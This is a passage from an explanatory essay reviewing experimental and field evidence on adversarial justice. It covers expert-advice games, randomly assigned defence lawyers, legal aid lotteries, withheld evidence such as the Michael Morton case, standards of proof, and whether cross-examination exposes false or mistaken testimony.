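| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 | 35 | 43 |
| Certain check | +22* | +54 | 45 | 38 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11* | +44 | 45 | 12 |

(The earnings are estimates from a regression, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents that anyone could actually earn.)

The small fines worked surprisingly well. An expert who lies gains $1 for each participant the lie turns from the right answer to the wrong one, by earning 50 cents instead of losing 50. With a typical audience of 11, a $15 fine makes lying a certain loss. A $1 fine should deter only an expert who expects to fool at most one person, yet it seems to have worked almost as well. Perhaps the experts expected to fool very few people, or perhaps the fine reminded them that lying was wrong. The experts made only 492 statements across eleven conditions, too few to show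 how close the two fines' effects are. The margin of error on the $1 fine's effect runs from 15 points to 67.

Checks without a fine did not make the experts significantly more honest, as one would expect, since an expert was no worse off if the experimenter caught a lie and replaced it. When checking was certain, the participants still did well because they always heard the right answer. When the chance of a check was 50 percent, they lost 9 cents on average on hard problems, while people working alone roughly broke even. The participants may have trusted statements that nobody had checked. Adding a $1 fine for getting caught made the experts much more honest, and the participants' earnings on hard problems rose to 43 cents.

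Letting the experts give reasons did not make them more honest. Each could make up to three arguments for an answer, either choosing from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or writing their own, and could reply to the other expert. In these versions the misleading expert lied every time, so participants never had two matching statements to rely on. They still did far better than people working alone, and significantly better than people who heard only the experts' statements without arguments.

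This makes sense if it is easier to check a solution than to find one. Someone who can't see how to set up an equation may still notice that one expert's steps follow and the other's don't. The experts could still lie, but participants could now check some of what they said, such as a step of algebra. The honest expert had a valid argument to offer, while the liar had to invent one that looked valid. Reasons also helped participants who were weaker at maths. Among those in the lower half of SAT maths scores, estimated earnings per problem were 7 cents with bare statements and 27 cents with reasons. In the upper half, they were 19 and 34 cents.

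But nearly all of the improvement over bare statements came from the easy problems, where earnings rose from 25 cents to 45, equivalent to about 95 percent correct if participants left no blanks. On hard problems, earnings stayed at 12 or 13 cents. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments on these problems were too difficult for most participants to follow, or turned into the experts calling each other liars. Fines and certain checks still worked on hard problems because they changed what the experts said, or at least what the participants heard, and did not require anyone to understand the maths.

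The experiment also doesn't show whether the liar contributed anything. No group read only one expert's arguments, so the participants might have learned just as much, or more, from one honest explanation. All of them also worked on a type of problem they had seen at school. Jurors hearing about blood chemistry for the first time are probably more like the participants who struggled with the hard problems.

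### One sender or two

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, compared two competing advocates with a single one. They put 192 students at the University of Trento into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and showed it to two senders. A third player, the decision-maker, guessed whether it was positive or negative. The first sender earned 800 extra points if the decision-maker guessed positive, and the second earned the same if the guess was negative. In one version of the game both senders reported a number to the decision-maker, and in the other only the first did. Senders lost 8⅓ points for every unit between their report and the true number.

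In theory, one sender was enough for the decision-maker to always guess correctly. If the number is zero or below, the first sender loses at least 800 points by reporting 96, and 800 is the most she could gain by it. A decision-maker could therefore believe only reports of 96 or more and never be wrong, provided that the sender knew this was the rule. Under this rule, a sender who sees a 5 has to report 96, at a penalty of about 758 points, to convince the decision-maker that the number is above zero, even though it is. The students did not play this way. Lone senders reported the exact number 56.5 percent of the time and otherwise mostly shaded it in their own favour, and decision-makers guessed correctly in 72.2 percent of rounds.

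With two senders, the decision-makers guessed correctly 74.0 percent of the time. Their earnings did not improve significantly, and the two senders together spent about 182 points per round on misreporting, compared with 86 for the lone sender. Each spent about as much as the lone sender had, so adding an opponent roughly doubled the waste without making either sender more honest. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued that adversarial litigation uses up resources for little gain in information.

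The decision-makers behaved much like Boudreau and McCubbins's participants. They were right 95 percent of the time when the two reports agreed on the sign, and 49 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the reports disagreed. These figures imply that the senders agreed in a little over half of the rounds. Following the average of the two reports would not have helped, because the published percentages imply that it had the correct sign in only about 71 percent of all rounds. The liar could exaggerate as easily as the honest sender, and neither could explain their report.

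Competition between senders looks much better when they cannot lie. In an experiment summarised by Albertazzi and colleagues, Sheth (2021) studied senders who could report the truth or stay silent. Other researchers had found that unravelling is incomplete with a single sender. Some bad news stays hidden, and receivers are not suspicious enough of silence. Sheth found that competition significantly increased disclosure and left receivers better off, although some information stayed hidden. This broadly fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that a rival's disclosures can make up for a judge's lack of suspicion.

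When experts can lie without penalty, the evidence on whether a second expert helps is mixed. Battaglini and colleagues (2019) had two experts speak at the same time, and Minozzi and Woon (2019) had them speak in turn. Neither team found that a second expert led to better-informed decisions when the truth lay on a single dimension. Lai and colleagues (2015) used several dimensions and found that two experts conveyed more information than one, which theory also allows.

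The experiments' results differ mostly because some made it easier than others to deceive listeners. In Sheth's experiment, advocates could withhold information but not lie, and a rival could reveal what they withheld. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, advocates could say anything, but listeners could catch their mistakes on easy problems. Albertazzi's senders could lie, and they could send only a number. When two numbers conflicted, decision-makers couldn't tell from them which was false, so they learned most when one sender chose not to lie. Fines for lying made that choice much more common in the maths experiments. Most courts have much weaker tools, however, because fining every lie requires someone who already knows the answer.

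The experiments also used different baselines. Boudreau and McCubbins compared two experts with none, while Albertazzi and colleagues compared two senders with one, who had already brought the decision-makers well above chance. The second sender had the same information as the first and so could add little except a contradiction. The senders in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment also had no information to search for, which removed the advantage that Lind and colleagues found when the facts were unfavorable to a partisan.

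Another experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016) does not fit this account. Two senders again spoke at the same time, but each sender's bias was now private. The outcome came close to full revelation, even though the senders could still lie without penalty.

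## Unequal lawyers and withheld evidence

Most of the laboratory experiments assigned sides at random, so the better advocates were as likely to argue for the truth as against it. In court, people with money choose their lawyers and successful lawyers choose their cases. The best lawyers may therefore have the best cases, so comparing winners with losers can't show how much the lawyer matters. But some courts and legal aid offices have assigned lawyers more or less at random, which makes the cases similar on average and leaves the lawyers as the main difference.

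### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Starting in April 1993, a Philadelphia court clerk logged murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office, which employs salaried lawyers. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest, at the county's expense. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes of 3,157 of these defendants, charged between 1994 and 2005.

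Among defendants first assigned to the public defender, 19.5 percent received life sentences, compared with 26.2 percent of the rest. This gap understates the lawyers' effect because many defendants switched, often after the public defender's office discovered a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, only 59 percent of the first group still had a public defender, and 16 percent of the second group had acquired one. A difference of about 44 percentage points in representation by a public defender therefore produced a difference of 6.7 points in life sentences, which implies an effect of about 15 points. After adjusting for the charges and the defendants' records, Anderson and Heaton estimate that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62 percent. They also estimate that public defenders cut their clients' expected time served by 24 percent.

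The evidence on guilt is weaker. Having a public defender lowered the chance of a murder conviction by an estimated 11 percentage points, or 19 percent, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. About 80 percent of each group were convicted of something. Public defenders' clients were also 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of them avoided a life sentence by admitting to a lesser charge.

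To find out why the lawyers differed, Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers. Appointed lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. They therefore earned more by going to trial, but not by preparing more. They also relied on judges for future work, and some interviewees thought judges preferred lawyers who got through cases quickly. Public defenders worked in pairs, had investigators, and spent more time with their clients, which helped when they had to persuade a frightened young man to accept a plea bargain.

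Comparing people accused of the same crime comes closer to holding the facts constant. In 89 of the Philadelphia cases, one of two defendants had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer. Twenty-five of the public defenders' clients were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of the others. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* made the same kind of comparison in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22 percent and the length of sentences by 10 percent. Two people accused of the same crime may have played different parts in it, so these comparisons are still reliable only if lawyers were assigned almost at random.

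### Lawyers doing the same job

Lawyers differ even within a single office, though the Philadelphia result might reflect only a bad way of paying lawyers. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) compared 76 public defenders in Las Vegas. Their office assigned them to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which cases would come up. Across 11,866 felony cases, 39 percent of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile than for clients of one at the 10th. Lawyers averaged about 156 cases each, so luck explains some of that gap, but chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand.

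In Las Vegas, a public defender with ten more years in the office obtained sentences about 17 percent shorter, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no measurable difference. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) found that the better lawyers in Travis County, Texas, tended to be less experienced and to come from lower-ranked law schools. Private lawyers there take misdemeanour cases in rotation from an alphabetical list. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of lawyers raised the share of cases dismissed by 6 points, against an average of 53 percent. Perhaps years in one public defender's office teach a lawyer how the local judges and prosecutors behave, while the Texas lawyers, who averaged 21 years in practice, had little left to learn. Whatever the reason, a court could not use lawyers' CVs to match advocates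 of equal ability.

Better lawyers in Texas helped Black defendants about twice as much as white ones. Mikdash and colleagues trace this mainly to cases where the law was ambiguous. One would generally expect skill to matter most in such cases, since clear ones leave less room for it.

Far fewer than 5 percent of the Las Vegas office's felony cases went to trial, so most of the difference between lawyers probably arose in bargaining with prosecutors rather than in front of a jury. Both sides presumably consider what a jury would do when they bargain, but these studies are only indirect evidence about persuasion in court.

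### Lotteries for legal help

Most people in American civil cases have no right to a free lawyer. Legal aid offices have more applicants than they can help, and a few have let researchers choose clients by lottery. The results of these experiments vary much more than those of the criminal studies.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied 207 disputes over unemployment benefits in the Boston area. Supervised Harvard law students offered to represent some claimants. Of those with an offer, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks. Around 39 percent of the claimants without an offer found help elsewhere, so the trial measured the effect of being offered a representative but could not usefully estimate the effect of having one.

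Greiner and Pattanayak suggest three explanations. First, the people who telephoned the Harvard office may have been unusually capable or had unusually good cases. Callers who received no offer still won 65 percent of the appeals they had brought themselves, compared with 47 percent for claimants across Massachusetts. Second, the issues may have been simple enough to manage without a lawyer. Third, the procedure may have made up for the missing advocate, since an official had already collected the documents and the judge questioned the witnesses first. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the first explanation is important, but if the third is right, an inquisitorial judge can reduce the harm done by unequal advocates.

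A later trial gives some reason to doubt that this always works. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. Nearly all of them had help with their forms, and a lottery decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others, even though the court provided mediation and the judges asked some questions. The same researchers ran a related trial in a Massachusetts housing court and found no effect. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, suggests that forceful mediators and judges who urged the parties to settle may have left the lawyers little to do, or that these lawyers' style of litigation served their clients less well.

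In *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, Seron and colleagues (2001) found that 22 percent of tenants with lawyers in New York City's housing court had final judgments against them, compared with 51 percent of those without. They describe this difference as "independent of the merits of the case". Random selection makes it unlikely that the tenants with lawyers simply had better cases, but it doesn't show that the lawyers won cases their clients deserved to lose.

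A lawyer can also change the outcome without winning an argument. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) randomly offered lawyers to 307 tenants in Memphis and compared them with 833 others. In their preliminary results, having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61 percent. Early in the trial, the lawyers could help tenants apply to an emergency fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed, the estimated effect at 180 days fell to 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Lawyers still delayed the quickest evictions, but much of their earlier success seems to have come from helping tenants get the money to pay their landlords.

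### Which outcome was right?

If similar cases end differently depending on the lawyer, something besides the facts is deciding them. But these studies can't show which outcomes were correct, because the researchers did not know who was guilty or who was entitled to stay in a flat.

Greiner and colleagues propose a way round this. They argue that the adversarial system rests on the assumption that the right answer will emerge when competent lawyers represent both sides. In the group offered lawyers, 97 percent of tenants and 86 percent of landlords had one, so by their argument that group's results should be a good stand-in for the right results. This is a fair challenge to a court that believes in its own procedure, but it isn't evidence that truth wins between equal advocates, because that is its premise.

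Knowing how many more acquittals better lawyers win doesn't show whether they make verdicts more accurate. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that with mediocre defence lawyers, courts convict 70 of the guilty and 10 of the 20 innocent. The conviction rate is 87.5% for the guilty and 50% for the innocent, so the truth advantage is 37.5 points. Better lawyers then win ten more acquittals. If those ten people are all innocent, the truth advantage rises to 87.5 points. If they are all guilty, it falls to 25. A study of lawyers would report the same ten-point fall in the conviction rate in both cases.

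Such studies do set a minimum for the number of errors, just as disagreements between a judge and a jury do. If the 11-point estimate for murder convictions in Philadelphia is right, the error rates for the two kinds of lawyer must average at least 5.5 percent. This calculation treats a murderer's guilty plea to a lesser charge as an error, though prosecutors might call it a sensible bargain.

### Evidence that only one side has

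Even an excellent lawyer can't use evidence she doesn't know about. In 1987, a Texas jury convicted Michael Morton of murdering his wife. The prosecution had not given his lawyers a transcript in which the grandmother of the couple's three-year-old son told an investigator that the boy had seen the killer, and that it was not his father. It also had not passed on neighbours' reports of a stranger with a van near the house. Morton spent almost 25 years in prison before DNA from a bandana found near the house identified another man.

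In the persuasion games described earlier, when one side misleads by withholding evidence, the opponent corrects the impression because he has that evidence or at least knows to ask for it. A criminal defendant often doesn't have the evidence or know to ask for it. The police do most of the investigating and give what they find to the prosecution, while the defence may have little money to investigate for itself.

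*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020), a report by the National Registry of Exonerations, examined 2,400 cases from the Registry's database of Americans cleared after conviction. It attributed 54 percent of the convictions at least partly to official misconduct. The most common kind was concealing evidence that favoured the defendant, which occurred in 44 percent of the cases.

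These percentages may not hold for wrongful convictions in general. The database misses concealment that nobody discovered, which would make the true share higher. But discovering hidden evidence is also one of the main ways to get a conviction overturned, so innocent people whose trials involved concealment may be more likely to reach the database than those whom an honest witness misidentified. Murder cases are also overrepresented, because lawyers and journalists put more effort into them. Nobody has a matching figure for how often officials conceal evidence when the defendant is guilty, so the percentages can't show how much concealment raises the risk of error.

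### What the rules of court add

Courts require prosecutors to disclose some evidence, rather than relying on the defence to find it. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence any favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Under later decisions, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. This is hard for a prosecutor to judge before the trial, when he has not yet heard the defence. If he is sure the defendant is guilty, he will easily conclude that the evidence would make no difference. Texas responded to Morton's case with a 2013 law that requires prosecutors to open most of their file on request, whether or not they think the contents matter. The law can't help when the police left a witness statement out of the file, and it helps only defendants whose lawyers have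 time to read what they receive.

Civil courts go further. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial. If a party deliberately destroys evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Jurors then draw the same conclusion from the missing evidence as the sceptical judge drew from the builder's silence, without having to work out the reasoning themselves.

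Other rules keep evidence out. American federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value. The rule against hearsay, which has many exceptions, excludes second-hand statements partly because the opposing lawyer can't question the person who made them. Both rules are meant to improve accuracy, on the theory that jurors would give such evidence too much weight.

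Excluding evidence works best if the jury never hears it. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies in which mock jurors heard inadmissible evidence and the judge told them to ignore it. The evidence still affected their verdicts, though jurors complied better when the judge gave a reason.

Some exclusion rules deliberately put other goals ahead of accuracy. When an American court excludes drugs that police found in an illegal search, it gives up reliable evidence to discourage such searches. Lawyer–client privilege lets a client keep even a confession to his lawyer secret. Its defenders say that clients would otherwise tell their lawyers less, so courts might get no more evidence and clients might get worse advice. The privilege protects the conversation, but a client cannot hide an existing document by giving it to a lawyer.

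The standard of proof serves a different purpose again. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, which minimises the expected number of errors if the court's probabilities are accurate. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is *k* times as bad, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds

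*k* / (*k* + 1).

The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 percent. Suppose that ten defendants are each 80 percent likely to be guilty. The criminal standard requires acquitting them all, which would produce eight errors on average, even though convicting them all would produce only two.

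Jurors may not apply the standard of proof as intended. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton (1985) gave mock jurors different standards of proof. Defining the standards in percentages changed verdicts as intended, but the usual legal wording did not. Courts still generally avoid giving jurors a percentage.

Professional rules bar American lawyers from knowingly presenting false evidence, and require them to tell the court about binding legal authority that hurts their client's case if the other side has missed it. Lawyers have no similar general duty to disclose damaging facts, so a defence lawyer who knows that a client is guilty may still argue that the prosecution has failed to prove it. Prosecutors have a broader duty to seek justice, but the Registry found that they were seldom disciplined for misconduct that had contributed to a false conviction. The prosecutor in Morton's case, who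 had since become a judge, was an exception. He gave up his law licence and was sentenced to ten days in jail.

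## Whether cross-examination exposes false testimony

One reason courts exclude hearsay is that nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. That reason makes sense only if cross-examination helps jurors tell true testimony from false. Researchers have found little sign that it does when witnesses are honestly mistaken, and mixed results when they are lying, although Wigmore was sure it helped.

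### Spotting liars unaided

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. On average, people were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe speakers. No group averaged more than 73 percent, and fewer than one in seven groups averaged more than 60 percent.

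A judgement this weak should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose, for simplicity, that people recognise lies and true statements equally well, 54 percent of the time each. They then call 54 percent of lies lies, but also 46 percent of true statements. An impression that a witness is lying therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by

54/46 ≈ 1.17.

A juror who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the witness was lying should now raise that to 54 percent. If she started at 10 percent, she should move to about 11.5 percent. Model instructions for one group of American federal courts nevertheless tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

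Few speakers in these experiments were in a position much like a witness's. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and more than half of the groups of speakers had no special reason to want to be believed. But higher stakes may not make jurors more accurate. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and suspect that this can make honest speakers look like liars.

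Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail*, found that people seldom rely on the wrong signs when judging whether someone is lying. People misjudge mainly because liars and honest people behave too similarly, so training jurors to watch for better signs would probably help little. A cross-examiner therefore has to make liars behave differently from honest witnesses, or find evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour.

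### Witnesses to staged thefts

An honest witness can also be wrong, in which case cross-examination has no lie to expose. Psychologists have studied such witnesses by staging crimes, with a known culprit, in front of unsuspecting people.

Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification*, had 127 people individually see someone steal a calculator and then try to pick out the thief from six photographs. Twenty-four witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen an innocent person were then cross-examined in front of mock jurors. Overall, the jurors could not tell the two groups apart. They did slightly better than chance when the questions were leading, equivalent to about 57 percent correct for an unbiased juror, and worse than chance when they were not, at about 42 percent. A witness's apparent confidence explained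 half the variation in whether jurors believed the testimony but was unrelated to whether the witness was right.

Lawyers objected that the questioners in such experiments were psychology students reading from a script. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989), in *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses*, therefore staged another calculator theft and had the witnesses questioned in a courthouse in Kingston, Ontario. Experienced trial lawyers and senior law students chose their own questions. Cross-examinations lasted from about 3 minutes to more than 35, and the prosecutor could question the witness again afterwards.

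The 178 mock jurors who watched the recordings voted to convict 68 percent of the time when the witness had identified the thief and 70 percent when the witness had identified an innocent man, so accurate identifications had roughly no advantage. The jurors noticed that the experienced defence lawyers revealed more flaws in the testimony, but they convicted 69 percent of the time whether the defence lawyer was experienced or not. In one trial, the defence lawyer declined to sum up because he thought he had destroyed the witness's credibility, and the prosecutor thought so too, but 73 percent of the jurors who saw that trial voted guilty.

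There were only eight witnesses of each kind, and their identification was the only evidence in the case. But the result makes the benefit of leading questions seen in 1979 look fragile, since real defence lawyers presumably asked many such questions.

In both experiments, every juror saw a cross-examination, so neither measured how well jurors would have done without one. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) made that comparison in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*. Their witnesses watched a video of a man switching bags at an airport, then chose a face from a set of photographs that did not always include him. The experimenter told half of them, "Good job! You got the guy", whether or not they had. Remarks like this make witnesses remember having been more certain than they were. New participants then watched the testimony, with or without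 a cross-examination about the remark, and said whether they believed each identification.

| Witness | Believed without cross-examination (%) | Believed with cross-examination (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, not praised | 66 | 75 |
| Mistaken, not praised | 36 | 30 |
| Accurate, praised | 64 | 72 |
| Mistaken, praised | 53 | 61 |

Cross-examination did not reduce the harm from the praise. The gap between accurate and mistaken witnesses was 11 points with or without it, even though 92 percent of the praised witnesses conceded that the remark might have affected them. Among witnesses who received no praise, the gap was 30 points without cross-examination and 45 with it, but Lebensfeld and Smalarz found no statistically significant effect of cross-examination. With 64 viewers in each group, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The questioner also followed a script and asked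 mostly about the remark. A good lawyer might have spent longer on the witness's view of the culprit and would have explained in a closing speech why the praise mattered.

People judged the witnesses who had received no praise much better than the mock jurors judged those in the Kingston recordings. One possible reason is that preparing for a trial removes the hesitation that reveals that a witness is mistaken. In a 1981 experiment that Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe, a mock prosecutor told some witnesses to rehearse because the defence would try to discredit them. The mistaken witnesses who received this warning became more confident. So the prospect of cross-examination can make honest mistakes harder to detect. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that mistaken identifications should be prevented at the police station, and many psychologists now recommend recording witnesses' confidence as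 soon as they make their choice.

These experiments may still underestimate cross-examination, because all the witnesses to a given theft had a similar view of it, so a lawyer could not show that one of them had stood too far away. In *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity*, Lindsay, Nilsen and Read gave some witnesses a good view and others a poor one. Participants who interviewed these witnesses could tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they believed too many of them, and the witnesses' own confidence ratings would have separated the two groups better.

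### What questioning does to the testimony

Cross-examination can help jurors judge testimony, but it can also change what the witness says. Children answer most accurately when interviewers ask open questions such as "can you tell me everything that happened?" One legal textbook calls such questions disastrous in cross-examination, because the witness may say something that harms the lawyer's case. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) explains that cross-examiners instead ask leading questions, which suggest the answer, and that textbooks encourage them to jump between topics so that the witness can't see where the questions are going. In court transcripts of children aged 5 to 13 who had alleged sexual abuse, 75 percent changed at least part of their testimony during cross-examination, though the transcripts don't show whether the changes were corrections.

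In 2003, Zajac and Hayne published an experiment in which they knew what the children had experienced. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station and interviewed them six weeks later. Eight months after that, an interviewer tried to talk each child out of four answers, whether right or wrong. She might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that somebody had told him to say so. The children gave up true answers as well as false ones, and became less accurate. Accuracy also fell among nine- and ten-year-olds, and when the interviewer challenged children within days of the first interview.

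Cross-examination can also make adults less accurate. Turtle and Wells (1988) showed adults and children a film of a simulated abduction. The next day, all age groups answered cross-examination questions less accurately than ordinary ones. Valentine and Maras (2011) found that adults under cross-examination changed true statements as well as false ones.

Some simple arithmetic shows why pressing a witness so easily does harm. Suppose that a share *a* of the witness's yes-or-no answers are right, and that cross-examination changes a share *s* of the right answers and a share *t* of the wrong ones. The witness becomes more accurate only if

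*t* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If 90 percent of answers are initially right, cross-examination improves accuracy only if wrong answers are more than nine times as likely to change as right ones. If 20 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones change, the questioning corrects most of the errors, but accuracy still falls from 90 percent to 78. This need not make the verdict worse, because jurors see the witness change an answer and don't have to accept the final one. They do, however, have to decide which answer to believe.

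Witnesses might abandon lies under cross-examination more readily than honest mistakes, because a liar knows the story is false. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested this with 149 children who took part in a staged event. The researchers coached some children to report a transgression they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen, and left a third group to describe what they saw. Most of the coached children lied in their first interview. In the second, cross-examination was more effective at getting the truth from them than repeating the ordinary questions.

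This is some of the best direct evidence for Wigmore's claim. But the cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true allegations, and it made children less accurate about neutral events. Whether a court should accept that trade-off depends on how many of the children who testify are lying. If very few are, cross-examination may produce more false retractions than true confessions, even if a lying child is much more likely to confess than a truthful child is to retract.

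### Why a partisan questioner causes false alarms

Fluet and Lanzi show that even a skilled cross-examiner facing a perfectly rational court has a reason to make honest witnesses look bad, so these results may not be due only to clumsy questions. In their model, a party can hide evidence but can't forge it, and cross-examination gives the court clues about whether the party has hidden something. The cross-examiner chooses how harsh to be, and harsher questions catch more deceivers but also trip up more honest people.

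Suppose 100 plaintiffs each produce a document that supports their claim. Forty have hidden a second document that would defeat it, and the other 60 have hidden nothing and deserve to win. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and is wrong 40 times. Under harsh questioning, the plaintiffs would react as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Reaction | Hid a document | Hid nothing |
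| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly shaken | 24 | 6 |
| Slightly shaken | 12 | 30 |
| Calm | 4 | 24 |

If the defendant's lawyer stops there, the court can see only that 72 plaintiffs are shaken. Half of them hid something, so none has shown that their claim is more likely than not to be good, and all 72 lose. The court again makes 40 errors, this time about 36 honest plaintiffs and 4 calm deceivers. Gentler questions that shook only the worst 30 would have led to fewer errors, but the defendant would have won 30 cases instead of 72.

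In the model, the number of errors stays the same because the cross-examiner increases the pressure until a plaintiff who fails is exactly as likely to have a good claim as a bad one. The cross-examiner stops there because, with any more pressure, the court would find for the plaintiff despite the failure. When the odds are even, the court would do equally well by ignoring the cross-examination.

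If each plaintiff's own lawyer then re-examines them, asking the question the cross-examiner avoided, the slightly shaken plaintiffs can explain themselves and the court can tell them apart from the badly shaken ones. The court now finds for all 42 slightly shaken plaintiffs, because 30 of them are honest and only 12 are deceivers. It is then wrong about 6 honest plaintiffs and 16 deceivers, 22 people in all.

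Cross-examination also affects how hard the parties look for evidence. Fluet and Lanzi's 2021 working paper gives the example of a patient who sues after a treatment goes wrong and may be hiding an old medical record that would explain the injury. Without cross-examination, the defendant searches for the record and finds it 70 percent of the time if it exists, and the court decides 20.9 percent of cases wrongly. If the defendant can cross-examine and the patient's lawyer can't re-examine, the defendant stops searching and relies on questioning. The court knows that nobody has looked for the record, so it becomes more suspicious of the patient, which makes harsher questioning effective. About 92 percent of patients with nothing to hide fail this questioning, and the share of cases decided wrongly rises to 33.4 percent.

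Re-examination does not always make up for the lost effort. In a numerical example in the published version, the court is right 76.8 percent of the time with no questioning, 73.7 percent with cross-examination alone and 77.4 percent with both cross-examination and re-examination. When Fluet and Lanzi assume questioning that more often makes people look deceitful, allowing both gives 76.0 percent, slightly worse than no questioning.

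In the model, the court knows how harsh the questions were and discounts the answers accordingly. Real jurors may discount too little, which could let a cross-examiner ask harsher questions and do more harm. The mock jurors who watched the Kingston recordings may have discounted too much, since most voted to convict even in the one trial where both lawyers thought the cross-examination had destroyed the witness's credibility.

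### Deterrence and documents

The best defence of cross-examination is that much of its value comes from deterrence. The judge Richard Posner argued in 1999 that the threat of it keeps some witnesses from testifying at all and others from giving false or misleading evidence. Experiments with mock jurors can't detect this benefit, because the researchers supply the witnesses. It is hard to measure in real courts too, because there is no record of false testimony that witnesses decided not to give.

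Deterrence depends on liars faring worse than honest witnesses. In Boudreau and McCubbins's maths experiments, the fines fell only on experts who lied, because the experimenter knew the answers. In the malpractice example, every patient who hides a record fails cross-examination, but 92 percent of those with nothing to hide fail too. Honesty therefore improves a patient's chances of passing by only 8 percentage points. Fear can also keep honest witnesses away. Zajac and colleagues report that many children who had testified about sexual offences were so upset by the process that they said they would not report it if they became victims again.

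Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, found that people rarely give sworn statements extra weight, as they should if the oath and the threat of questioning make witnesses more honest. In several experiments, including national surveys, he described the same political claim either as testimony or as an ordinary public statement, and this seldom affected what people believed. Calling the claim testimony made no clear difference even when participants also saw a photograph of a man taking the oath. Arthur Lupia had earlier found that an expert's prediction about air traffic control was more persuasive if the expert had testified under oath. Nyhan found the same effect when he reanalysed the data, but little effect in two similar experiments from the same survey, on airbags and Medicare premiums. He suggests that one reason may be that perjury is rarely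 prosecuted. His participants did not watch anyone face hostile questions, however, so he tested the reputation of testimony rather than cross-examination itself.

Cross-examination is more likely to expose false testimony when the questioner has independent evidence. In an Illinois murder trial in 1858, a witness said he had seen the attack by bright moonlight. Abraham Lincoln, for the defence, had him repeat this several times and then produced an almanac showing that the moon had been low in the sky. The almanac would have been useful anyway, but because the witness had repeated his claim, he could no longer say he had seen by some other light.

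Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) tested the same technique with Swedish police trainees, who interviewed mock suspects about a wallet stolen from a briefcase. They trained some interviewers to get the suspect's full account before revealing the evidence. Guilty suspects who didn't know what evidence the police had often told stories that didn't fit it. The trained interviewers judged guilt correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the others. However, the interviewers were trying to judge guilt correctly, not win a case, so the experiment doesn't test the technique under a partisan's incentives. The technique also needs evidence the suspect doesn't know about. Disclosure before a civil trial gives cross-examiners more documents to work with, but it also lets a dishonest party see which documents his story has to fit.

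## Opposing expert witnesses

Few jurors can check a DNA profile or a psychiatric diagnosis for themselves, as Lincoln's jurors could by reading an almanac. Courts therefore let expert witnesses give opinions on such matters, while ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw and heard. In an adversarial trial, each side usually chooses and pays its own experts. If an expert relies on bad science, the judge should exclude the testimony. If the judge admits it, the opposing expert should be able to explain to the jury what is wrong with it.

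### Whether hiring changes an expert's mind

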